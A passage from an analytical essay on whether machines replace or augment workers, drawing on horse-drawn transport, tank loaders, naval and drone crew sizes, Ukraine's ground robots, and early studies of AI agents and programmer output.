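| Napoleon's army in Russia, 1812 | 4 |
| German army, March 1939 | 6.3 |
| Soviet army in the field, January 1945 | 8.5 |

By this measure, eighty years of railways and twenty-five of trucks had barely reduced these armies' reliance on horses. Germany used about 2.75 million horses and mules over the whole war, and the Soviet Union about 3.5 million. Davie finds that the Soviet army was no more motorized in 1945 than in 1941, even with the vehicles its allies had sent.

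A truck nevertheless needed far fewer people for the same work. By Davie's figures, a light German wagon of 1940 carried 750 kg about 40 km a day behind two horses, or 30 tonne-kilometres. A truck carrying 3 tonnes for 150 km, in round numbers, does 450, as much as fifteen wagons. With one driver to a vehicle, it saves fourteen drivers and thirty horses. The German army also had one member of its veterinary service for about every eleven horses, so the truck saves two or three of those as well, though the need for mechanics and fuel crews offsets part of the saving. Unlike trucks, horses also had to be fed when idle. In a corps of 30,000 men and 4,300 horses, the men needed 60 tonnes of supplies a day and the horses 86.

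Germany lacked the trucks and fuel to replace its horses. The *Intelligence Bulletin*'s "German Horse Cavalry and Transport" (1946), an American army report, states that only 52 of Germany's 322 divisions were armoured or motorized in November 1943. That year the German army cut the motor vehicles of an infantry division on the Eastern Front from about 950 to 400, because it could not keep more running, and raised the number of horses from 5,300 to 6,300. About two extra horses for each lost vehicle could not have hauled nearly as much, so these divisions presumably became slower. The United States had plenty of fuel and factories, and its army in Europe moved supplies by truck.

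Armies gave up cavalry at different times for similar reasons. Britain mechanized most of its regular cavalry regiments between 1928 and 1939. Germany abolished cavalry as a separate arm on 19 September 1939, less than three weeks into the war, and later converted its one remaining cavalry division into a tank division. But from 1943 it had to form new mounted units, and by early 1945 it had six cavalry divisions, largely because bombing had crippled its factories but not its horse farms. The last mounted American unit to fight was the 26th Cavalry Regiment in the Philippines in 1942, according to the U.S. Army Military History Institute's *Candidates for U.S. Cavalry "Lasts"* (2011). The American army stopped buying horses in 1944, although its mule purchases had peaked only the year before, according to the WW2 US Medical Research Centre's *Kits of Veterinary Personnel*. The Soviet Union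 kept cavalry divisions until the early 1950s.

Farms went through the same sequence. *What steam power and generative AI have in common* describes how steam ploughs, which existed from the 1830s, replaced hardly any horses because they weighed more than 30,000 pounds, broke down often and cost more than a small farmer could afford. Steam threshers and reapers worked better, but they still had to be pulled, and a farmer who needed horses for one job saved little by relieving them of another. The petrol tractor changed this once it was small, cheap and able to do most farm jobs. Henry Ford's 1917 model cost less than $1,000. American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920, nearly 20 million in 1930 and fewer than 3 million in 1960. The long delay and steep fall match the O-ring model, in which a machine may not be worth using until it can take over several tasks at once.

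Some economists doubt that workers could share the horses' fate, because comparative advantage leaves people some work, as in Gans's example of sorting mail. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* answers that a worker also costs something to keep, and the remaining work may not cover that cost. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor is free to haul another 10 ton-miles, so the horse has a useful job. But if those 10 ton-miles earn a dollar and the horse costs a dollar and a half a day to keep, the owner does better without it.

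Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed, as the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. A reader raised this as an objection to the essay, and its author replied, tentatively, that stables, veterinary care and the farmer's own time had not become cheaper. Restrepo's proof that total wages do not fall also fails for horses, because they had no land and no way to run a farm, and so could not withdraw to a separate economy.

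People who had worked with horses found other military jobs. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that the services replaced their horse trainers, breeders and carers with drivers, welders and mechanics. Military horses now mostly do work that only a horse can do, such as pulling a coffin at a funeral. American soldiers still found mules useful in the mountains of Afghanistan in 2001. In 2025 the US Army planned to cut its horse and mule programmes from seven to two and find new homes for 141 horses. According to *Big Army to keep (some) Horse Units Afterall*, a post on the military history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, the Army has since decided to keep some of the other programmes.

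### The fourth member of a tank crew

The American army's cavalry thought of the tank as a new horse. Crane, Lynch and colleagues recount in *The Force Management Challenge* that a 1920 law assigned tanks to the infantry, so the cavalry called its own "combat cars". The M2A1 medium tank of 1939 had a crew of five. By the 1950s designers had eliminated the hull machine gunner, leaving a commander, a gunner, a driver and a loader, who loaded each shell by hand.

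The Soviet T-64, which entered service in the 1960s, replaced the loader with a machine. In tanks of this family, the shells lie in a ring below the turret. The gunner selects a type, the ring turns to bring up the right shell, and a mechanical arm lifts it and rams it into the gun. Without a standing loader, the turret can be lower and the tank smaller, so the same weight of steel protects it better. Smaller crews also let the same number of soldiers man more tanks, and the Soviet army wanted as many tanks as it could get. A thousand crewmen can man 250 tanks with crews of four, or 333 with crews of three. France, Japan and South Korea later built tanks with automatic loaders too.

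The United States, Germany and Britain kept a human loader in the tanks they built from the 1970s onward. A trained loader can put a 120 mm shell into the gun in about seven seconds, roughly as fast as an autoloader, at least until he tires or the ground gets rough. More importantly, loading takes very little of his time, so he also keeps watch, mans a machine gun, helps repair broken tracks, refuels, and can take over for a wounded crewman.

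When a machine replaces the loader, fewer people share the night watches. Suppose the tank stops for eight hours near the enemy and two crewmen must be awake at all times, which makes 16 hours of watch to share. In a crew of four, each man stands watch for four hours and sleeps for four. In a crew of three, each stands watch for five hours and twenty minutes and sleeps for two hours and forty minutes. After several such nights, the smaller crew will probably drive and shoot worse, even if the machine loads perfectly.

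Ammunition safety is often part of this debate. Shells stored in a ring beneath the crew can blow the turret off when something penetrates the hull. The American Abrams keeps most of its ammunition behind blast doors at the back of the turret. The French Leclerc has an automatic loader but also stores its ready shells in the back of the turret, so the danger comes from where the shells are stored, not from replacing the loader.

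The saving in crew also looks smaller when everyone who supports the tank is counted. An American armoured division at the start of the 1940s needed 3,243 vehicles, only 1,140 of them combat vehicles. If a modern battalion has 44 tanks and 600 soldiers, removing every loader cuts its strength by about 7 per cent, and it may still need some of those soldiers as mechanics or guards. Weight has recently strengthened the case for automatic loaders. Armour and electronics have made Western tanks very heavy, and the US Army has planned an automatic loader and a crew of three for the M1E3, the next version of the Abrams.

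### A warship designed for forty sailors

The US Navy went much further with the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters. It planned a core crew of 40, plus about 15 sailors to operate the weapons and sensors for a particular mission and a helicopter detachment, for a total of fewer than 80. The frigates the ship was meant to succeed had crews of about 200. Sensors monitored the engines, and a few people at consoles could steer and run the ship.

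Automation accounted for only part of the reduction in crew size. A frigate's crew spends much of its time maintaining the ship, and on the new ships contractors and shore teams were to do most of that work. The remaining sailors still had to stand watch, cook, clean, handle ropes and fight fires, and modern consoles do little to reduce the number of people needed to fight a fire.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2014 on the first long deployment, in which the USS *Freedom* spent ten months away in 2013, mostly operating from Singapore. The Navy had raised the core crew from 40 to 50 for the voyage, but the auditors found that the sailors still slept only about six hours a day, against a Navy standard of eight. The crew depended on contractors who flew out from the United States for regular maintenance.

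In 2016, after a series of engine breakdowns, the Navy merged the core and mission crews into one crew of 70 and assigned two such crews to each ship, instead of the planned three crews for every two ships. This raised the number of sailors per ship, excluding the helicopter detachment, from about 83 (one and a half crews of 55) to 140. A frigate has 200, so automation still reduced the number of sailors needed. But the count omits contractors, and the ship was less heavily armed than many frigates. The Navy later formed teams of sailors to take back some of the routine maintenance.

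In a 2017 report, the auditors found a similar problem across the fleet. From 2003 to 2012, the Navy deliberately reduced the crews of its surface ships. Spending on crews fell at first, but rising maintenance costs offset the savings. Ships were also getting older and sailing hard in those years, so smaller crews may not explain the whole increase. Still, a sailor who chips rust or changes a filter on time prevents a larger repair later, and a navy that compares only crew sizes will miss the added repair costs.

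### How many people keep one drone in the air

Remotely piloted aircraft still need a crew on the ground. The US Air Force's Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, each need a pilot and a sensor operator, who aims the camera. According to Air Force figures reported by the *Los Angeles Times* in 2011, it took 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours and 180 for a Reaper, while a mission by an F-16, a fighter with one pilot, took fewer than 100.

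The 168 people who work on the Predator fall into three groups. About 60 people near the war zone launch, land and repair the aircraft. About 40 fly it by satellite link, usually from the United States. The remaining 60-odd study the video and pass on what they see.

The comparison with the F-16 exaggerates the drone's relative staffing needs, because a fighter's mission lasts a few hours and the drone's figure covers a whole day. A crewed surveillance plane is a fairer comparison. Suppose it carries two pilots and two operators and can watch a target for five hours. Covering a full day takes about five flights, or 20 crew places. The drone needs only 6, because a pilot and a sensor operator work eight-hour shifts and three pairs cover the day. Its crew stays on the ground, so it does not have to land when they are tired. Almost all the other jobs remain, since the crewed plane would also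 need mechanics, and the same analysts for its video.

Commanders asked for far more video because each hour of it had become cheaper. In a 2014 report, the Government Accountability Office found that the Air Force had more than tripled its number of drone pilots since 2008 and still did not have enough. The service wanted ten pilots for each continuous patrol, to allow for leave and training, and had set 8.5 as the minimum. Its goal in those years was 65 patrols at once. At 168 people per patrol, that would take about 10,900 people, not counting those who manage or train them.

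The Air Force first took pilots from crewed aircraft to fly remotely piloted ones, then created a separate career with shorter training, so more people could qualify. By the headcount test, the technology complemented people, although we can infer little about pay from this. The figures apply to large aircraft that stay up for most of a day, not to the small, cheap drones used in the war in Ukraine.

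Better software could still reduce the number of people needed. If one pilot could supervise four aircraft, 65 patrols would need about 160 pilots instead of 650. But pilots are only a small part of the 168, and the largest reduction would come from software that analyzes the video. If commanders then asked for four times as much video, the number of analysts might not fall.

### The soldier's load

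All of these cases bear on a popular argument that military technology expands what each soldier does and does not replace the soldier. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that studies internet policy, bases this argument on the weight soldiers carry. A Roman legionary in full kit carried about 45 kg, an American soldier today carries about the same, and British and South Korean soldiers carry about 40 kg. Equipment has become lighter and more precise, but soldiers have used the difference to take on more duties. On this view, new tools mostly replace older tools. Tanks replaced horses, while cavalrymen moved into the tanks and did a wider range of work. The group expects AI to follow the same pattern, for example by training soldiers with a far greater variety of simulated situations than an instructor could invent.

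This is partly right. Germany's last cavalry division of the early war years became a tank division, and the US Army built its first armoured force partly from mechanized cavalry. The steady weight of soldiers' packs also suggests that armies use savings to add capability instead of lightening the load.

However, the weight each soldier carries doesn't show how many soldiers an army needs. The human back sets the limit, so soldiers will carry about 40 to 45 kg whether the army has a million soldiers or fifty thousand. After 1970 the great powers mobilized a much smaller share of their populations, but packs did not get lighter. The automatic loader is an even simpler counterexample, because it removed one of the four tank crewmen and widened the duties of the other three.

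Horses became more productive before machines replaced them. Davie reports that between the early seventeenth century and 1820, better roads and breeding enabled English horses to pull twice the load on three-quarters of the feed. On a canal, a horse could pull about fifty times as much as on a road. Railways gave horses new work at the stations, and artillery gave them more in 1917. An observer in 1900 who reasoned as the Internet Governance Project does would have concluded that technology augments horses. But the American horse population had fallen 70 per cent from its peak by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960. We should therefore expect to see each worker's role grow both in the years before replacement and in cases where replacement never happens.

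Counting the horse as a tool, as the argument does, also leaves out the people who worked with it. When one truck replaced fifteen wagons, one driver had a bigger job and the other fourteen had to find different ones. Most of them could, because an army at war needed mechanics and gunners. Horses had only strength and speed to offer, so they had no other work once machines supplied both more cheaply. Cavalrymen could learn other tasks, but that ability protects people only while there are tasks that machines do worse or at greater cost.

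Each of the four outcomes turned on a different condition.

| Case | Task the machine took | Work that remained | Needed for the same work | Condition that decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | Long hauls first, then nearly all hauling | The last few miles at first; later ceremonies and some mountain transport | Roughly fifteen wagons and drivers before, one truck and driver after | Whether one cheap machine could do every hauling job, and whether the army had the fuel and factories to run it |
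| Tank loader | Lifting and ramming shells | Watch, repairs, refuelling, replacing the wounded | Four in each tank before, three after | Whether a smaller, lighter tank was worth more than a fourth pair of hands |
| Littoral Combat Ship | Monitoring engines, much of the work of running the ship | Maintenance, watches, cleaning, firefighting | About 200 on a frigate; 83 per ship in the plan and 140 after 2016, plus contractors | Whether someone ashore could do the maintenance that the missing sailors used to do |
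| Remotely piloted aircraft | Carrying the crew | Flying, aiming the camera, launch, repair, studying the video | About 20 crew places a day in a crewed plane, 6 for a drone; 168 people in all behind a Predator patrol | Whether commanders wanted so much more video that it outweighed the saving in crew |

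## What drones and ground robots have done to the need for soldiers in Ukraine

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian soldiers drove supplies to the front and carried out the wounded. By late 2026 remotely operated robots did much of this work. The war comes close to testing whether machines can replace soldiers, because an army short of people has every reason to use machines wherever it can. Around Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, about 2,000 Ukrainian troops faced 6,000 Russians at the end of 2024, according to the military news site SOFX. Severini (2026) argues in *War by Other Means* that even an inferior robot is worth buying for a country in Ukraine's position if it preserves a limited supply of workers and conscripts.

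The shortage also makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose a brigade needs 2,000 infantry and has 1,000. If robots reduce the need to 1,400, the brigade is still 400 short and discharges nobody, so the only sign of replacement is fewer vacancies. A trench may also be empty because the army had nobody to send, rather than because robots replaced the soldiers. Ukraine does not publish the size of its front-line infantry, so most of the evidence concerns tasks, missions and new units.

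### The assault near Lyptsi

On 20 December 2024 the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) relayed a report by the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard of its first ground attack using only robotic systems. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) reconstructs the operation from interviews with the brigade's officers. No Ukrainian soldier was on the field during the attack. Fewer than 100 people took part from a distance, including pilots, planners, logisticians and support staff, and they launched around 30 ground and air machines, about one for every three people.

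Every machine had its own pilot, because the brigade had no software that let one person control several. The pilots sat in different places and followed the battle on a shared video feed. The brigade's commander gave them a week to organize the attack. They rehearsed it three times and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours ahead. The assault lasted one or two hours. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones*, the planners describe simulating each robot's route with physical and virtual models, but two ground robots still got stuck.

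Severini writes that the machines set up a defensive perimeter around the captured ground, but the officers told the Kyiv Independent that infantry moved in and secured the position as soon as the ground robots had finished. Ukrainian troops still held it two months later. The officers' account is probably better because they were closer to the event. Machines did the most dangerous part of the job, but the gain lasted because infantry held the ground. Nobody has published an estimate of how many soldiers an ordinary assault on the same position would have taken, so the case shows that the brigade exposed fewer people to danger, but not that it needed fewer.

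Attacks of this kind have continued, with mixed results. The 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers surrendered to a force of drones and ground robots in July 2025, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot on the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea that Ukrainian commandos had raided two years earlier. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes both raids. In the autumn, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots towards Russian lines without any soldiers, but Russian drones stopped them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Combat is a very small part of what ground robots do, though, at about 2 per cent of their tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade.

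### The eight people behind one drone

Watling (2024), in *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*, argued that machines like these would not shrink armies. Watling, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, travelled in June 2022 with a Ukrainian unit that wanted to fly a camera drone over Russian positions. Although the drone was autonomous, the unit sent a convoy of vehicles and eight people into no-man's land, where they set up a communications array and stayed for several hours. The mission needed an operator, a technician, a communications specialist and soldiers to protect them. Others surveyed the radio spectrum beforehand, and image analysts had to study the pictures.

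Watling considers a squad of twelve soldiers in three teams that is given a small drone and a tracked robot with a machine gun. Two of the teams have to stay as they are, because they storm trenches, climb into buildings and guard prisoners, which the robot can't do. The third provides covering fire, which the robot does better than a human gunner. But someone has to supervise the robot, since Watling has seen such robots keep firing at targets they had already hit and get stuck at a farm gate. That person needs a companion in case of injury, and so does the drone's operator, who sees only a screen. The machines therefore make the squad more lethal without necessarily making it smaller.

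Armies can save some crew by grouping robots together. Two people could oversee the engagements of a platoon's robotic anti-tank weapons, but the battalion then needs mechanics, software specialists and a vehicle to tow broken robots home. Watling concludes that technology often "displaces people but does not eliminate them", and that no evidence supports the claim that robots make up for falling troop numbers in land forces.

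Part of this argument depends on the operator being near the robot. Watling's later RUSI paper, *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025), describes Ukrainian ground robots whose drivers sit in the brigade's rear and steer remotely. A two-second video delay would probably crash a small attack drone, but it hardly affects a robot moving at 12 to 15 km an hour. These drivers need no convoy or guards, although a repair team still digs in nearer the front.

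Drone crews are still in danger. A reconnaissance team's equipment can weigh 1.5 tonnes, so the team can't move quickly, and its transmissions reveal its position. Russian specialist units now treat drone control centres as their main tactical target, according to *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, published by the American think tank CSIS.

The evidence since 2024 supports Watling's view of the demand for new specialists. Ukraine formed a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in June 2024. Its commander, Robert Brovdi, wrote that it needed at least three times as many crews to reach far enough behind the Russian lines (The Lowdown Blog, *Ukrainian Drone Pilots Target Russian Infantry As Armor Has Been Destroyed*, 2026). By September 2026 Ukraine was forming its second new drone brigade of the year and had apparently begun recruiting for it (Stanovych,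 *Second drone brigade in two months*, 2026). Russia, which is much less short of people, planned to have 165,500 in its drone forces by the end of 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief warned (UNITED24 Media, *Russia Plans to Expand Drone Forces to 165,500 by Year End*). Russia's recruiters targeted students, but the contracts did not rule out a transfer to the assault infantry.

The Unmanned Systems Forces make up 2.5 per cent of Ukraine's military personnel and account for 35 per cent of hits on enemy targets, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* ("Unmanned Systems Forces", 2026). These figures don't show that a drone soldier does fourteen times an average soldier's work, because the other 97.5 per cent includes cooks, mechanics and infantry whose main job is to hold a position, and other branches have their own drone crews. Still, the figures give a ministry a strong reason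 to put its next recruit in a drone unit.

### Supplies and casualties

Ground robots have replaced soldiers most in carrying supplies to the front and evacuating the wounded. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports that Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 7,511 such missions in January 2026, 14,059 in May, 25,136 in August and 31,769 in November. The November count is about one mission every 80 seconds, and the total for the eleven months was 203,019. Units earn points for verified missions and can exchange the points for equipment, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping.

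According to Bidochko, the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May. Missions per unit stayed about the same, at 64 in January and 61 in May, so the growth in missions came from more units adopting robots. The 3rd Assault Brigade increased its robotic deliveries from 30 tons a month in January 2025 to 300 tons a month in January 2026, and it now uses robots for all battlefield evacuations. In November 2026 a battalion commander estimated that robots handled about 80 per cent of front-line logistics in the Third Army Corps (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*, 2026).

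Whether a delivery robot saves labour depends on what it replaces. Trucks bring supplies to distribution points in the rear, pickups and motorcycles carry them farther, and soldiers may have to walk the last stretch. The table compares three ways of moving the brigade's 300 tons. The robot's time of about five hours per trip is based on the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, which reports that one robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours moving. The other loads and times are invented.

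| Method | Load | Trips a month | Hours of work per trip | Hours of work a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup with a driver and a guard | 500 kg | 600 | 2 | 1,200 |
| Robot with one remote driver | 200 kg | 1,500 | 5 | 7,500 |
| Soldiers on foot | 25 kg | 12,000 | 3 | 36,000 |

In this example a robot takes about six times as much labour as a pickup and a fifth as much as soldiers on foot. Before drones patrolled the roads, the pickup was the better choice. Now Russian drones can spot and attack a pickup within minutes, so soldiers would often have to walk instead, and in those cases the robot saves labour. If Ukraine found a way to keep Russian drones off the roads, drivers might go back to their pickups.

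Ukraine says that it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that these losses forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The numbers are doubtful, because the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally is only 3,213 since 2022. But the claim about supply runs is plausible, because Ukraine also loses robots quickly. The head of Tencore, a Ukrainian company that makes them, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day.

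Robots can reduce the need for recruits without eliminating a single post, because an army also has to replace the people it loses. The Ukrainian General Staff estimated in a 2024 model that systematic use of ground robots could cut losses by up to 30 per cent in the units they support. For example, a unit of 1,000 that lost 50 people a month would need 600 replacements a year, or 420 if its losses were 30 per cent lower. The unit would still have 1,000 posts, but the country would have to find 180 fewer people a year to fill them. In a long war this may be the largest saving in people that robots offer, and it would not show up in a count of posts.

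### How many machines one person can run

A remotely operated machine needs an operator for as long as it works. An autonomous machine frees its operator to run other machines only if it needs little attention. The autonomous reconnaissance drone Watling describes still needed eight people. Bidochko finds that most systems sold as autonomous follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles while an operator makes the important decisions. The head of the Ukrainian firm Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Each additional drone therefore generally needs another operator.

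The ratio matters most for machines that must run around the clock. Suppose a brigade keeps 60 robots running day and night to do work that used to take 200 soldiers. Operators work in three shifts, and each robot needs another person to load and repair it.

| Robots per operator | Operators for 60 robots | Total people for 60 robots | Total people for 240 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 240 | 960 |
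| 4 | 45 | 105 | 420 |
| 20 | 9 | 69 | 276 |
| No operator needed | 0 | 60 | 240 |

With one operator for each robot, the brigade needs 240 people where it used to need 200. Headcount falls below 200 once an operator can run about 1.3 robots, and at four robots it is down by almost half. After that, better software saves fewer and fewer people, because the brigade still needs 60 people to load and repair the robots. The last column shows what happens if commanders respond by using four times as many robots. The brigade then needs more people than it did before it had robots, even with no operators. Ukraine ordered over 22,000 of these machines between January and July 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*, so the growth of the fleet matters as much as the number of robots each operator can run.

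For supply missions the ratio matters less. At five hours each, November's missions took about 160,000 hours of driving, a month's work for roughly 1,000 people driving 150 hours each. That is a small number in an army of several hundred thousand. Pilots fly the small attack drones that explode on their target one at a time, but each pilot can fly many in a day. *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* (Bidochko, 2026) gives projected production for 2026 as five million. If each crew launched ten a day, about 1,400 crews on duty each day could use them all.

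Richard Drake's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (RUSI, 2026) treats human attention as the main limit on how many cheap machines an army can use. An operator who now flies one machine minute by minute would instead tell a group of them what to search for or follow, approve any attack, and step in when something went wrong. Software would handle the navigation. Drake also notes that training an operator takes three or four weeks, which is manageable for one person but much harder across thousands of machines, especially when the software and radios need updating every six to twelve weeks.

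Software began to take over the driving of ground robots in 2026. In November, a Ukrainian unit scanned a route with a laser and built a 3D map of it, and AI then drove a robot along the route for almost 20 km with no one steering (Mukhina 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). Tencore's software drove robots on a front-line route for 17 hours (Katola 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). One person could hardly steer for that long, so the software replaces at least two drivers working in turn.

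In Mukhina's case, the crew used the time it gained to watch for mines and Russian drones. This is the focus mechanism in Gans and Goldfarb's model, in which a worker freed from one task does the others better. The robot is more likely to arrive, but it still occupies the same crew. The army needs fewer people for the same deliveries only if that crew can take on a second robot, and a commander who has just lost several robots may prefer to keep the whole crew watching over one.

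### Whether machines can hold ground

The main argument against replacement is that only infantry can hold ground. In the 2025 RUSI study, Watling reports that Ukrainian infantry typically occupy positions of two or three people because drones make any larger group a target. By 2026, according to the analyst Rob Lee in ChinaTalk's *Ukraine War Tactical Update*, some infantry were staying underground for six months at a time, and teams of drone operators had become the real front line. Livingstone's *'We don't have infantry'* (early 2026) likewise describes a front that machines increasingly hold.

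Watling finds that Ukraine used drones to make up for a shortage of recruits, and that the shortage weakened its defences enough for groups of two to five Russians to slip between positions. A thin line of soldiers is therefore not necessarily a sign that machines have replaced them, since replacement would mean an equally strong defence with fewer people. Watling recommends a large influx of new recruits, which would make little sense if drones had removed the need for them.

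In late 2025 a Ukrainian unit held a front-line position for 45 days with a single remotely controlled robot armed with a machine gun, which it serviced every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*. If operators watched its camera around the clock in eight-hour shifts, the robot needed three operators to replace the two or three soldiers who would normally occupy such a position, plus others to reload and repair it. In that case it saved no labour, but nobody had to live in the trench. If the same three operators could watch five such positions, they would replace ten to fifteen soldiers.

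The Atlantic Council article expresses doubt that this will extend to harder cases, such as when small Russian groups get into a town and soldiers have to clear it and stay there. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has said that robots already take people out of the front line but can't yet replace them at scale.

The US Army is nevertheless converting most of its infantry brigades from about 4,500 soldiers to 1,900, with drones and sensors meant to make up the difference. Small Wars Journal's *Who Consolidates Gains?* (2026) calls the new brigade a Potemkin force. It argues that American commanders in Afghanistan and Iraq kept asking for more troops because drones and missiles could not protect a population or seal a border. This objection is stronger for Ukraine, which has to hold its own towns, than for a country that could avoid those tasks by not occupying anyone.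 The US Army is cutting posts in peacetime based on a forecast, while Ukraine's army, which uses these machines every day, is asking for more people.

### Cheaper prediction and human judgement

Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) gives an economic reason to expect people to remain important. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a picture is a truck. Judgement means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. A forecasting system can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. When the price of one good falls, the goods people use with it become more valuable, just as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. On this view, AI makes good data and sound human judgement more valuable by lowering the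 cost of prediction.

Lindsay adds that AI works best where institutions have already made the task regular and agreed on its purpose. Both conditions are scarce in war, so he expects AI to do better in logistics, administration and medicine than in combat. Ukraine's experience fits this prediction fairly well. About 19 in 20 of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and Bidochko finds that robots do best on repeated missions over known routes. The robot that drove itself for 20 km followed a route that soldiers had first turned into data. Most of the supply robots have human drivers, though, so the figures are better evidence of which tasks suit machines than of which suit AI.

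Lindsay's argument is about the value of judgement, not the number of people exercising it. If one officer can direct forty machines instead of four, that officer's decisions are worth more, but the army may need fewer officers. Autor and Thompson's study found the same pattern among American accounting clerks, whose pay rose as their numbers fell. Lindsay also wrote when nearly all AI did what he calls prediction, but software that chooses its own path around a crater has started to take over some small judgements.

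Operators' preferences suggest that this will happen unevenly. In 2025 an experienced drone commander told Watling that pilots would never let software steer the end of an attack if they still had a working video link, because the software was much less effective against most targets. They did see value in it against objects with a regular outline, such as antennas. By this account, the software was useful mainly when the enemy had cut the pilot's link to the drone.

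### A fighting force made mostly of machines

Severini expects an army's fighting force to become mostly machines, while people move into maintaining, improving and training them. Some Ukrainian commanders expect this too. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles* reports that Brovdi predicted in 2024 that drones and ground robots would eventually replace infantry. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, has argued that units that actively use ground robots could need up to 30 per cent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026 and perhaps 80 per cent fewer later.

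Biletskyi's corps is one of the heaviest users of robots, so his estimate deserves attention, but no public count of infantry confirms it. Earlier forecasts of this kind have a poor record. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) lists several, including a British analyst's prediction in 2017 that the US military would have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025. An American general suggested in 2014 that robots could replace a quarter of American troops by 2030, and the head of Britain's armed forces said much the same about British troops in 2020. The forecasters assumed that the machines would be ready and said less about who would run them, which has been the harder constraint in Ukraine.

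If machines come to do most of the fighting, the size of the army will depend on how many support troops it needs, and civilians will do some of the support work. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make ground robots, and by mid-2026 the Defence Ministry had certified seven private schools to train robot operators. A soldier who leaves the trenches to repair robots for a manufacturer no longer counts as part of the army but still works for the war. The number of soldiers could fall a long way before the war needs fewer people, as with the contractors who took over American support jobs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

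## What studies of AI at work have found

Ukraine's ground robots created work such as driving, loading and repair, most of which the robots can't do themselves. Office work may be different, because an AI system that writes a program can also check one. Since 2025 researchers have measured how much paid work AI can complete alone, how much more programmers produce with it, and whether employers have hired fewer people. AI's abilities have grown much faster than what firms deliver with it, and total employment has so far changed little.

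### Freelance projects that AI can complete

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, on whole freelance projects. The researchers collected 240 projects, mostly by paying freelancers for past work, in fields including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

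The agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then decide by majority whether its work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Partial success earns no credit, so an agent that delivers an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes fails that project.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six projects, or 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each passed about 21 per cent.

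That score does not show that AI could take over 41 per cent of remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. The automation rate also gives a cheap logo the same weight as an expensive building design. Manus's successes in 2025 made up only 1.2 per cent of the total price of the projects, about half their share of the number of projects.

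The index also leaves out the cost of checking. A real client has no freelancer's version to compare with, so they have to check whether the agent has succeeded. Suppose, with invented prices, that an attempt by AI costs $20, checking it costs $30, and a freelancer charges $200. A client who tries AI first spends $50, plus $200 whenever the AI fails. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, the average cost is $245, which is more than hiring the freelancer straight away. At 41.3 per cent it is $167. Trying AI first saves money only when the success rate is above 25 per cent, so steady improvement can have no effect on clients' choices until it passes that point, and then a large one. In the model of *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, firms make this comparison using a risk-adjusted cost, which also includes the likely cost of errors, broken rules and damage to their reputation.

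### Programmers write far more code than they release

Researchers can count software changes at each stage of development. A programmer submits a finished change as a pull request, colleagues review it, and someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set its engineers a goal of doubling merged pull requests per person within twelve months by using AI.

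At one company, the average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

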